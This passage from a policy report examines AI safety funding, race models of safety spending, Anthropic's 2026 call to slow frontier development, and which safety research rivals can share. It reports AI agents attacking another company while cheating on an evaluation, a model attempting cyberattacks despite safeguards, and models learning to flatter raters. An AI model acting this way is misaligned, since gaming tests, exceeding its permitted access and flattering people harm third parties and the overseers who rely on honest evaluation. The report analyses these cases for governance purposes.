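| US: National Science Foundation, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 20 million | 2023 | University research, partly with foundation money |
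| Private: Coefficient Giving | About 40 million | 2025 | One call for technical safety research |
| Private: Schmidt Sciences | 10 million | 2025 | Academic research on the science of AI safety |
| Private: OpenAI | About 7.5 million | February 2026 | Its gift to the Alignment Project, included in the first row |

The rows add up to a misleading total, because they cover different periods and some of the money appears twice. The table also leaves out research inside AI companies and defence agencies, which may be larger than several of these programmes combined. All of this funding is small compared with what companies spend on making models more capable.

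Even so, the British government stands out among the public funders. Canada's budget is about $7 million a year, less than CAISSI's. The American government's civilian programmes are modest for a country that makes most of the frontier models, and private American money partly fills the gap. One call for proposals from Coefficient Giving offered as much money as four years of CAISSI's budget. Private funders can move faster and take more risks than governments, but they can also change their priorities without having to explain why.

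*The AI Alignment Funding Boom*, a guide for grant applicants on the commercial website Granted AI, mentions $200 million in safety grants. That order of magnitude is plausible, but the site has a business interest in making the field look well funded.

AISI's smaller grants are also open to applicants abroad. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, foreign universities and nonprofits can apply to the Challenge Fund, which pays for work on subjects such as cyberattacks and the manipulation of AI systems. An earlier AISI programme funded 20 projects on risks to society as a whole, including failures in financial markets and energy grids.

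### Which countries write the papers

A widely used count by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found about 30,000 papers related to AI safety from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research. About 40% of the safety papers had at least one author at an American institution, and about 12% had one at a Chinese institution. The count ends before any government had set up a safety institute, so it is better evidence of the field's early years than of its state in December 2026.

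The method has other weaknesses. A computer program classifies papers as safety research, and a broad definition of safety includes a lot of work that alignment researchers would not consider part of their field. The data cover English-language work best, so they probably understate China's share. They also miss research that companies post only on their own websites or don't publish, so they probably understate the American share too.

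International co-authorship is less well measured, and the credit each country gets for a shared paper depends on the counting rule. Suppose two Americans and one Briton write a paper together. If each country with an author gets full credit, the paper adds one to both the American and British totals, and national shares can add up to more than 100%. If credit is divided by author, the United States gets two-thirds of a paper and Britain one-third. To measure collaboration, which neither total shows, a researcher has to divide the number of papers with authors in more than one country by the number of all papers whose authors' locations are known.

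Even a good co-authorship figure would leave out much of the cooperation. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026), a study of how AI agents come to agree with one another, has links to the Technion in Israel. Its acknowledgements list Coefficient Giving and Google, both American, as well as the Israel Science Foundation and the European Research Council. If all its authors worked in Israel, a count by author address would classify it as purely Israeli, even though some of the funding came from the United States and Europe.

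### What Americans give and receive

American researchers receive grants from the Alignment Project on the same terms as everyone else. A British grant of a few hundred thousand pounds can pay for work by a professor at Yale or Stanford that no American agency has offered to fund. Americans also help set the project's direction. At least five of the seven expert advisers listed by the UK AI Security Institute work at American universities or research organisations.

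AI companies in the United States benefit mostly from the published findings, whether or not they paid into the fund. OpenAI said its contribution would support independent teams testing different assumptions from its own. OpenAI may also expect some goodwill from a government whose institute, AISI, tests its models, although there is no sign that the contribution affected those tests.

American organisations also give money and computing power to researchers abroad. Coefficient Giving supported both the London midtraining study and the Israeli one, and Google gave the Israeli group an award and cloud credits. AWS credits support projects in the British programme. Anthropic runs a fellowship for new alignment researchers, open to people with the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, according to Granted AI.

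Nearly all of this American support is private. It continued while the US government declined to back the Safety Report and voted against the UN panel, which suggests that research cooperation can survive a good deal of diplomatic disagreement. But foreign researchers depend on decisions by a few American companies and foundations, whose money would be hard to replace at short notice.

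## How competition affects spending on safety

A developer that spends three extra months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that does not. Governments face a similar choice when they decide how many precautions to ask of their own companies. Mathematical models of this choice show when competitors can be careful without losing too much and when each has a reason to cut corners.

### A race between two teams

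*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level, s.

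A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much the team minds losing. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake. If the leader wins with safety s, the laggard can expect (1 − e)s. To overtake, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below s minus the lead, and its expected payoff is then the same number. It has no reason to overtake as long as

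s − lead ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ lead / e.

The leader therefore chooses s = min(1, lead / e). With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), it chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, it chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. Doubling the lead to 0.6 at full enmity would have the same effect.

If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8 at e = 0.5, the laggard could win with just under 0.5. The laggard would race, because that is better than the 0.4 it could expect from letting the leader win.

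In the model, a lead of 1 equals all the performance a team gives up by going from no precautions to complete safety. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese AI models trailed American ones by four months in early 2026. If complete safety would delay an AI model by a year, that gap would amount to a lead of about a third. Nobody knows how long the delay would be, so this only gives a sense of scale.

### More teams and more information

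Armstrong and colleagues compare different kinds of race by drawing each team's capability at random from between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The table shows the chance of disaster under their formulas with μ = 2, where the range of capabilities is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
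|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams make these races more dangerous, partly because the leader is usually less far ahead of the team in second place. A team that does not know where it stands has less reason to cut corners, because it cannot tell whether doing so would change the result.

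Both patterns have exceptions. When enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats many others.

The model is deliberately simple. The race happens once, luck plays no part, all teams are equally hostile to each other, and only the winner can cause a disaster. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down and that no customer chooses a product because it is safer. Its percentages are therefore not forecasts for AI, but comparing them shows which changes raise or lower the risk.

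### Races that luck can decide

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. Precautions lower a state's performance, and the state with the higher performance is more likely to win. How much more likely depends on the size of its lead, d, and the race's "decisiveness", m. The leading state wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)). For d = 0.3, that is 57% when m is 1, 86% when m is 6 and more than 99% when m is 20. If m is infinite, the leading state always wins, as in the 2013 model.

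High decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because a little extra speed is likely to determine who wins. When decisiveness is low, a state gains very little by cutting precautions, so both states keep most of them.

The earlier warning about information also applies less widely in this model. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but they cut their precautions sharply when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In one simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge became more dangerous than private knowledge only once m, the measure of decisiveness, passed about 6.

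Rivals can get this kind of information from published evaluations. The British and American test of Kimi K3 indicated to American and Chinese developers that a substantial gap remained in cyber skills. In this model, that should usually ease the pressure to cut corners, while a report that the gap had closed could increase it.

The paper illustrates its argument with the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles without proving that they had them. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have slowed that race. The launch of Sputnik sped up the space race by revealing that it was close, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. The researchers chose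 these examples to illustrate their model, so the examples do not test it.

### When sharing safety knowledge helps

Armstrong and colleagues treat the tradeoff between safety and speed as fixed, but research can make a technology safer without making it slower. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) studies how such research affects a race between two states. In its model, both states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the most powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning the race but is more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

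A safety discovery makes each use of a powerful AI system less dangerous, but it may also persuade a state to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back. This effect is known as risk compensation. For example, if a lagging state's most powerful system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, the state might use a weaker one with a 5% chance until a safety discovery persuades it to switch.

- A discovery cuts the 20% to 15%, and the laggard switches to the powerful version. The risk rises from 5% to 15%.
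- A better discovery cuts the 20% to 3%. The laggard switches, but the risk falls from 5% to 3%.
- If the laggard was already using the powerful version, both discoveries reduce the risk.

Simulations in the 2022 draft show the same pattern. With enmity at 0.3 and one state ahead, both states can hold back from deploying their most powerful version if its risk is above about 20% per attempt. Between about 17% and 20%, only the laggard holds back, and below 17%, both always deploy it. A discovery that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore remove all restraint, while a much larger reduction would make the race safer overall.

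Sharing safety knowledge is most likely to help when the improvement is large or when the recipient would deploy its strongest system anyway. Sharing is therefore more likely to reduce risk between bitter rivals than between mild ones, because bitter rivals show less restraint to begin with and so have less of it to give up.

Both situations occur in AI. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, so better ones would probably have reduced the danger. Anthropic was already holding back Mythos, and modestly better safeguards might have tempted the company to release it too early.

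Stafford and colleagues also find that a race with a wider gap can be more dangerous than a close one. A laggard that is far behind, or that only moderately dislikes its rival, tends to wait. A capable laggard facing a bitter enemy is more likely to gamble, and in that case the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports experimental support for the effect in its title. A larger U.S. lead over China could therefore reduce or increase the risk, depending on how China responds. Reducing enmity is a safer goal, since in both models it never makes a disaster more likely.

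*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) also describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can have reason to keep such a pact without an outside enforcer. When the prize for winning is large, however, the pact works only if the laggard is neither too close to the leader nor too far behind.

### Money and computing power

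In November 2026 Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in its stock market debut, according to the Associated Press. That is about 8,000 times CAISSI's annual budget and 1,000 times AISI's. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. CAISSI's budget appears not to have grown in that time.

The large gap between investment in AI companies and public budgets for safety research is weak evidence that competition reduces spending on safety. Investors' money also pays for serving customers and for the companies' own safety research, and public budgets can stay small for reasons unrelated to any race. A better test would be whether the share of each company's staff and computing power that goes to safety falls when rivals catch up.

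Companies have said little that would allow such a test. Anthropic says it has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks but gives no number. OpenAI once promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the alignment of superhuman AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites reports that OpenAI broke this promise and notes that the company disbanded the team in 2024. The episode fits the race models, though OpenAI may have had reasons other than competition.

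### Government priorities since 2025

The idea that the United States is in an AI race predates the current administration. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at all cognitive tasks. The Trump administration made the idea of a race central to its policy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and that his administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

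The conversion of the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in 2025 fits the same pattern. In the race model, a government that treats a rival's success as a national defeat has high enmity, so its developers can take fewer safety precautions with any given lead.

The record for 2026 is more mixed. The June order on pre-release review, the September accord and the Super Intelligence Force all came from the administration that had promised to win the race, though most of these measures were voluntary. They followed the arrival of Mythos and several incidents in which AI systems broke into other companies' networks. Visible danger seems to have moved the government toward precaution even though the competition with China continued.

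### How customers, recruits and courts can reward safety

Some precautions help a company compete. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that Anthropic's focus on safety helped it win large business customers because its safer models were also more reliable.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a similar effect in recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". His account needs independent evidence because he is describing his own company's strategy and gives no figures.

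On 12 September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, including desks, badges and laptops. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly made the same commitment, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Reputation probably played a part. Pressure from the White House may have too, as its September accord called for similar steps.

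In the two-team model, a leader with a lead of 0.3 under full enmity could maintain a safety level of 0.3 without losing the race. If customers' preference for safer products made up for half the performance lost to safety, the leader could maintain 0.6. Legal liability would instead make a reckless victory less attractive. If a winner that caused a disaster had to pay damages worth half the prize, the leader could maintain about 0.63, because a laggard that cut its safety to 0.33 to win would expect to gain nothing.

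These incentives work best for ordinary failures. Customers notice when a model deletes their files, but they have less reason to pay for precautions that protect strangers from a cyberattack. Legal damages deter a company only if a court can trace the harm to that company and it can afford to pay. A catastrophe could meet neither condition, so market pressure is likely to be weakest against the risks that most worry alignment researchers.

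### Dario Amodei's call to slow the frontier

In January 2026 Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that substantially slowing AI was untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep going if democratic ones stopped. By autumn he was calling for a slower pace.

Others at Anthropic had moved in that direction first. In May, co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 458* (Clark 2026) that slowing down would probably be good if it were possible, but that development would continue at "breakneck speed" without global coordination. In June, Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, according to Semafor. The company reported that its model Claude was writing 80% of its code.

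In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that no company could risk slowing down alone.

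Amodei made his own proposal in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing course. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and this development could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. Second, in July a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, while trying to cheat on an evaluation. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

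His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its staff, models and training methods, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. They may need government waivers to do this without breaking antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking that each side complies.

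Training would continue under the plan, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe and have outsiders confirm it. Amodei argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to show the behaviour that now worries researchers. Today's models are much more useful to study, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

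The reaction showed both support and distrust. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Joe Benton, who had just left an Anthropic safety team, said that many safety researchers felt their companies were "trapped in a race" and that less careful people would take their place if they stopped.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

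These critics have identified a real conflict of interest. If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead, so the proposal would benefit Anthropic whether or not Amodei's fears are sincere. The race model cannot settle the antitrust question, because it makes having fewer competitors look safer but omits the higher prices and weaker accountability that could follow. The first step is easier to trust than the second because Anthropic took it alone and it exposes the company to outside scrutiny.

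In November, Amodei proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. A law would bind companies that refuse to join a voluntary agreement, and elected officials would set the terms.

### Does an American lead buy time for safety?

Supporters of an American lead argue that a country comfortably ahead can test its systems longer without losing the race, while one barely ahead has to hurry. This follows directly from the two-team model. In January Amodei described such a lead as a buffer that democracies could use to build AI more carefully. Many of these supporters also believe that the first country to control AGI could dominate the others, and they would prefer that country to be a democracy.

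The lead helps only if American companies use it for safety, and competition with one another limits how much they can. Suppose the leading American company is 0.3 ahead of its closest Chinese rival, with enmity at 1. If that were its only competitor, it could maintain a safety level of 0.3. But if another American company is 0.02 behind, with enmity at 0.2, the leader can maintain a safety level of no more than 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1. In this example, domestic competition prevents the leader from using most of the national lead for safety.

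Coordination between American companies, the purpose of Amodei's second step, could free up only a modest amount of time for safety work. He hopes for an extra year or two, but the gap with China is four months. American companies that slowed down for a year could lose their lead unless export controls on chips widened it or China slowed down too.

Staying ahead can also use up the time that a lead is supposed to provide. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can pull others toward better practices but also speeds up the whole field. A company with a lead can therefore act cautiously, but it still needs some other reason to do so.

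### Does racing itself create the danger?

Rendall and colleagues argue that trying to win the AI race could leave the United States worse off in three ways. It might lose. The race might cause a war, for example if a government attacked because it feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Or developers in a hurry might build AI that nobody could control, in which case no country would win. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet intent on racing to superintelligence, so an American policy of trying to win could help start the race.

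Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the case for racing, which they present as a prisoner's dilemma. In each cell, the first number is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

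Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is worth less than these numbers imply, because even the winner faces the risks of a rushed technology and may not be able to dominate the losers. Suppose that racing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4. If its rival holds back, a country now does better by holding back too, since it gets 3 instead of 2.5. If its rival races, it still does better by racing, since it gets 2 instead of 0. Each country's best choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, and diplomacy can change those expectations.

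One good argument for racing is that progress on alignment may depend on progress in AI itself, because researchers need advanced models to study and to help with the work. If so, slowing AI development would also slow safety research. Amodei's view that today's models already offer plenty to study weakens this argument for now, but the argument could become stronger again if researchers learned all they could from current models.

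A country also cannot rely on restraint it cannot observe. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model of competing firms, supports this concern. In the model, when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm would stop if its rivals did. But if firms cannot monitor one another well, they fall into a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the others will stop first. Embedded evaluators could reduce this problem among American companies. The United States and China have no comparable way to check on each other's developers, so the case for mutual restraint depends heavily on whether they can build one.

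## Which research can be shared without giving away an advantage

Some safety research also makes AI models more useful, so a country that shares it may help a competitor. Training on human feedback is the best-known example. A developer shows people two answers to the same request and asks which is better. It trains a second model to predict their choices, then trains the main model to write answers that the second model scores highly. People tend to prefer honest, polite answers that follow the instructions and solve the problem, so the main model becomes both better behaved and more useful.

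In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. A rival that learned the technique would have gained a safer model and a much better product. It could also have chosen which behaviour to reward. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that human feedback can train a model to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology just as well as to respect freedom and equality.

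### What a country could lose by cooperating

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks that a government takes when it works with a rival on technical safety research:

- The work could make the most capable models more capable everywhere. A government that wanted such gains only for its own side would count this as a loss.
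- The rival could gain more from the work than its partner does, and so catch up.
- The work could expose other secrets. To study whether AI could attack a country's power grid, for example, researchers may need detailed knowledge of the grid.
- The rival could use the project to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software or misusing computers meant for research.

Bucknall and colleagues then rate four areas of research against these risks.

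| Area | More capable models everywhere | Rival catches up | Other secrets exposed | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

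Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a rule about how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to act. They have the lowest ratings because they mostly record what all parties already know. Their main weakness is that countries and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own technology.

Verification means checking claims, such as how much computing power went into training a model. The parties can limit what a rival learns by agreeing in advance which facts to check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Some risk remains, because an inspector might notice how a data centre's security works, and a partner might build a backdoor into the verification tools to fake compliance. Developing the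 tools in the open and paying people to find flaws would make a backdoor harder to hide.

Evaluations are riskier to share because testers need techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and those techniques can also improve products. For example, telling a model to think step by step was once useful mainly in tests, and some developers have since built it into their systems. A test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a score to aim for.

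Infrastructure covers shared computers and software. A computing cluster built for safety research could also train a dangerous model. The rating is less informative for evaluation software such as AISI's Inspect, which Bucknall and colleagues think is unlikely to expose national secrets.

No rating in the table is higher than moderate. One reason may be that Bucknall and colleagues chose areas where cooperation had already begun or had prominent supporters, so the table leaves out some of the most sensitive research. The ratings are also expert judgments rather than measurements, and they cover only the risks. An area with moderate risks could still be the best choice if the benefits were large. Carnegie Endowment (2026), for example, considers methods of testing for dangerous new abilities among the most valuable things that the United States and China could share, although evaluations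 are rated riskier than protocols in the table. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the framework in support of its own list of shared topics.

### RAND's more cautious advice

A January 2025 RAND commentary suggests that the United States would be safer avoiding technical subjects with China altogether. It recommends topics such as risk management, incident reporting, "red lines" that models should not cross, and the practical lessons of running a safety institute. The two governments have since started with one of these topics, incident alerts, as Lim and Kok (2026) describe in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

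RAND also thinks the United States could learn from such exchanges. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, which American officials were still discussing.

RAND is concerned that better "seatbelts and brakes" could encourage Chinese organisations to "drive faster and more dangerously", for example by putting safer but still unreliable AI into military systems. This could happen even if a safety technique did nothing to improve a model's abilities. The race models include the same effect, called risk compensation. It also applies to some non-technical subjects, since a convincing risk management procedure could persuade a general to trust a system too early.

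Chinese researchers are highly skilled and would probably discover most American techniques on their own eventually. RAND accepts this but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. How much secrecy helps depends on the technique. If a Chinese laboratory would need two months to work out a technique, keeping it secret gains two months at most, and less if the idea leaks.

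Bucknall and colleagues agree with RAND about protocols but seem to differ over verification, a technical subject that RAND does not discuss. A strict rule against technical cooperation would exclude verification research, which most needs a rival's participation because neither country is likely to trust a checking device that the other designed alone.

### Human feedback, interpretability and dangerous tests

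The United States would now give up very little advantage by sharing the basic technique of human feedback, because Chinese researchers already have it. Bucknall and colleagues cite a Peking University paper for the technique's effect on performance. A rival would gain more from the material behind a particular product, such as people's ratings, the model that scores the answers and the settings that worked best. Research on how the technique fails is easier to share. For example, a model can learn to flatter its raters, and a published warning helps every developer look for the problem.

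Interpretability research studies a model's internal workings, for instance to check whether it is pursuing an aim its answers do not reveal. Its main purpose is safety, but according to RAND, a few discoveries have inspired model designs that are more efficient without being safer. Efficiency is especially valuable to Chinese developers because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips.

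A few cases are a weak reason to restrict a whole field, particularly one that could help detect dangerous models. It would be better to check individual findings for efficiency gains before publishing them. Studies of open-weight models are the easiest to share, because anyone can already examine those models. A study of a closed American model needs more care, since it may reveal how the developer built the model.

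Test sets for dangerous biological or cyber knowledge are the hardest of these to share. RAND warns that developers could use cyber tests as training material. The questions and correct answers in biological tests may themselves help someone make a weapon. Publishing a test also spoils it, since later models may be trained on the answers.

A partner can sometimes use a test without seeing it. Bucknall and colleagues mention early trials of secure computing environments that keep test data private. The test's owner would load the questions, the developer would load the model, and both would receive only the results. This would suit two allies that trust each other's computers but still want to limit copying. Rivals would first have to agree on who should build the environment.

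Governments can also explain how they test without sharing the test questions. Some methods have already spread this way. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an assessment that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for frontier risks have come close to those in the United States and Britain.

### How to check a claim about AI

If two countries agree to report every training run above a certain size, each needs a way to check that the other is not hiding one.

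A data centre has 10,000 chips, and each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second but is busy only 40% of the time. Over 30 days, one chip performs

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10²¹ operations.

Together, the 10,000 chips perform about 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training computation at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. An inspector who knows the number of chips and how long they ran can calculate the most computation any training run at that site could have used, without seeing the model, its data or its code.

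The calculation could understate a training run if the country used an undeclared data centre or combined several sites. The chips might also have been serving customers, so the inspector needs some way to tell that work from training. The inspector would learn little about how the finished model behaves even from an accurate count, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power.

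*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, discusses three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Bucknall and colleagues describe methods that seem to fit each one: inspectors could visit data centres, cryptography could show that an audit's reported results are accurate, and devices on or near the chips could record how much computing the chips do.

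None of these verification methods is ready to support a treaty. Bucknall and colleagues say that methods for verifying how chips are used are at an early stage, and that techniques for mathematically proving how software behaves are badly underdeveloped for language models. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that a country would struggle to prove its AI system has a promised property, because people can still trick AI systems into misbehaving.

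Verification is nonetheless attracting serious research. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a large report led from Oxford, lists more than 20 institutions, including Stanford, Harvard and a centre for nuclear nonproliferation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that an American AI programme under government control include a dedicated verification project and work on standards with other countries. This would let the government negotiate limits later if it found it could not build the technology safely.

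Countries could also start by exchanging information, which requires no new devices. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. Inspectors could check these disclosures later. This exchange would be riskier than sharing research on methods, because a list of data centres could help an attacker choose targets.

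### What to publish and what to withhold

The table applies the four risks to each kind of work. The last column covers material that a government or company would normally withhold, even from allies.

| Kind of work | Publish | Share with allies only | Share with a rival | Keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | The general technique and its known failures | Scoring models used to study a safety problem | Warnings about faults that could make a model dangerous | Full training recipes and commercial rating data |
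| Interpretability | Methods tested on open-weight models | Findings about unreleased models | Ways to detect hidden aims, after a check for efficiency gains | Design details of closed models |
| Dangerous biological or cyber tests | Scoring methods and summary results | Selected tasks and practice networks, under strict controls | Definitions of danger levels and general test design | Weapons knowledge and flaws that nobody has repaired |
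| Verification methods | Designs and code, so that anyone can look for flaws | Results of trial inspections at sensitive sites | Jointly built prototypes and trials on agreed equipment | Site security, weaknesses in chips and model weights |

The column a finding belongs in can change over time. A security flaw belongs in the last column until the software's maker repairs it, and usually in the first column afterwards. A technique that gives an American company an advantage today may be common knowledge in six months.

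### American help with nuclear locks

In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about the basic design of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war, so better Soviet locks made Americans safer. Rendall and colleagues cite this precedent to argue that every country has a reason to spread solutions to the alignment problem.

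A 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined when the United States did and did not share nuclear safety technology with rivals, including the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing depended largely on how complex the technology was and how far the two sides trusted each other, according to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Early locks on nuclear weapons were simple enough for American officials to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Sharing more complex technology required engineers from both countries to work together closely, so each side risked exposing its own secrets.

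RAND also concludes from these cases that some history of contact helped American and Soviet specialists cooperate, and that having much less contact with specialists in China and Pakistan hindered sharing even when other circumstances favoured it. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness, which could have increased the overall danger.

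Contact between experts does not by itself protect cooperation from politics. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how Stanford researchers worked with Chinese nuclear experts between 2014 and 2020 on subjects such as security against terrorists, building on long relationships between scientists in the two countries. The two governments also opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in about 2016. By July 2026, according to the American nonprofit NTI, strategic competition had derailed official work on nuclear security. Experts still met at the centre that month, but unofficial talks cannot replace an agreement between governments.

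### The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. More than a decade later they had still not ratified it, because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. Their solution, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, was for each country to explode a nuclear device at its own test site, and for scientists from both to measure both explosions and compare their methods.

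Private cooperation had helped show that such visits were possible. In September 1987, fourteen American scientists went to the area around the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, where they and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions as part of a project on verifying a test ban.

The official experiment's first nuclear explosion took place in Nevada in August 1988, and its second at Semipalatinsk in September. The Americans favoured CORRTEX, which uses a buried cable to measure how fast the shock wave spreads. The White House said in a statement held by the Reagan Library (1988) that the tests had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive. The White House was praising its own preferred method, but the experiment did lead to an agreement on verification. The treaty came into force in 1990, according to the same centre's *Lab-to-Lab*.

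The visits did transfer sensitive information. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the Americans saw data on the size of Soviet explosions and the geology of the Soviet site for the first time. Both governments accepted the exposure because it was limited and mutual, and because they wanted the treaty. The Nevada test, held only to try out the monitoring, cost $25 million, which an American official called fairly inexpensive for a nuclear test.

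An AI version could use a model of no commercial or military value. Each country would train the model on an agreed number of chips while inspectors from the other estimated the computing power used. The host would then reveal the true figure. Both sides would learn which measuring methods worked without opening a frontier company's data centre to inspectors.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

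Sharing many alignment techniques would carry more risk of strengthening a rival than sharing locks for nuclear weapons did. Training on human feedback, for example, makes a model more useful, whereas a lock does not make a weapon's explosion larger. Verification research is closer to the nuclear precedents, because a better way to count computing operations does little to improve a model.

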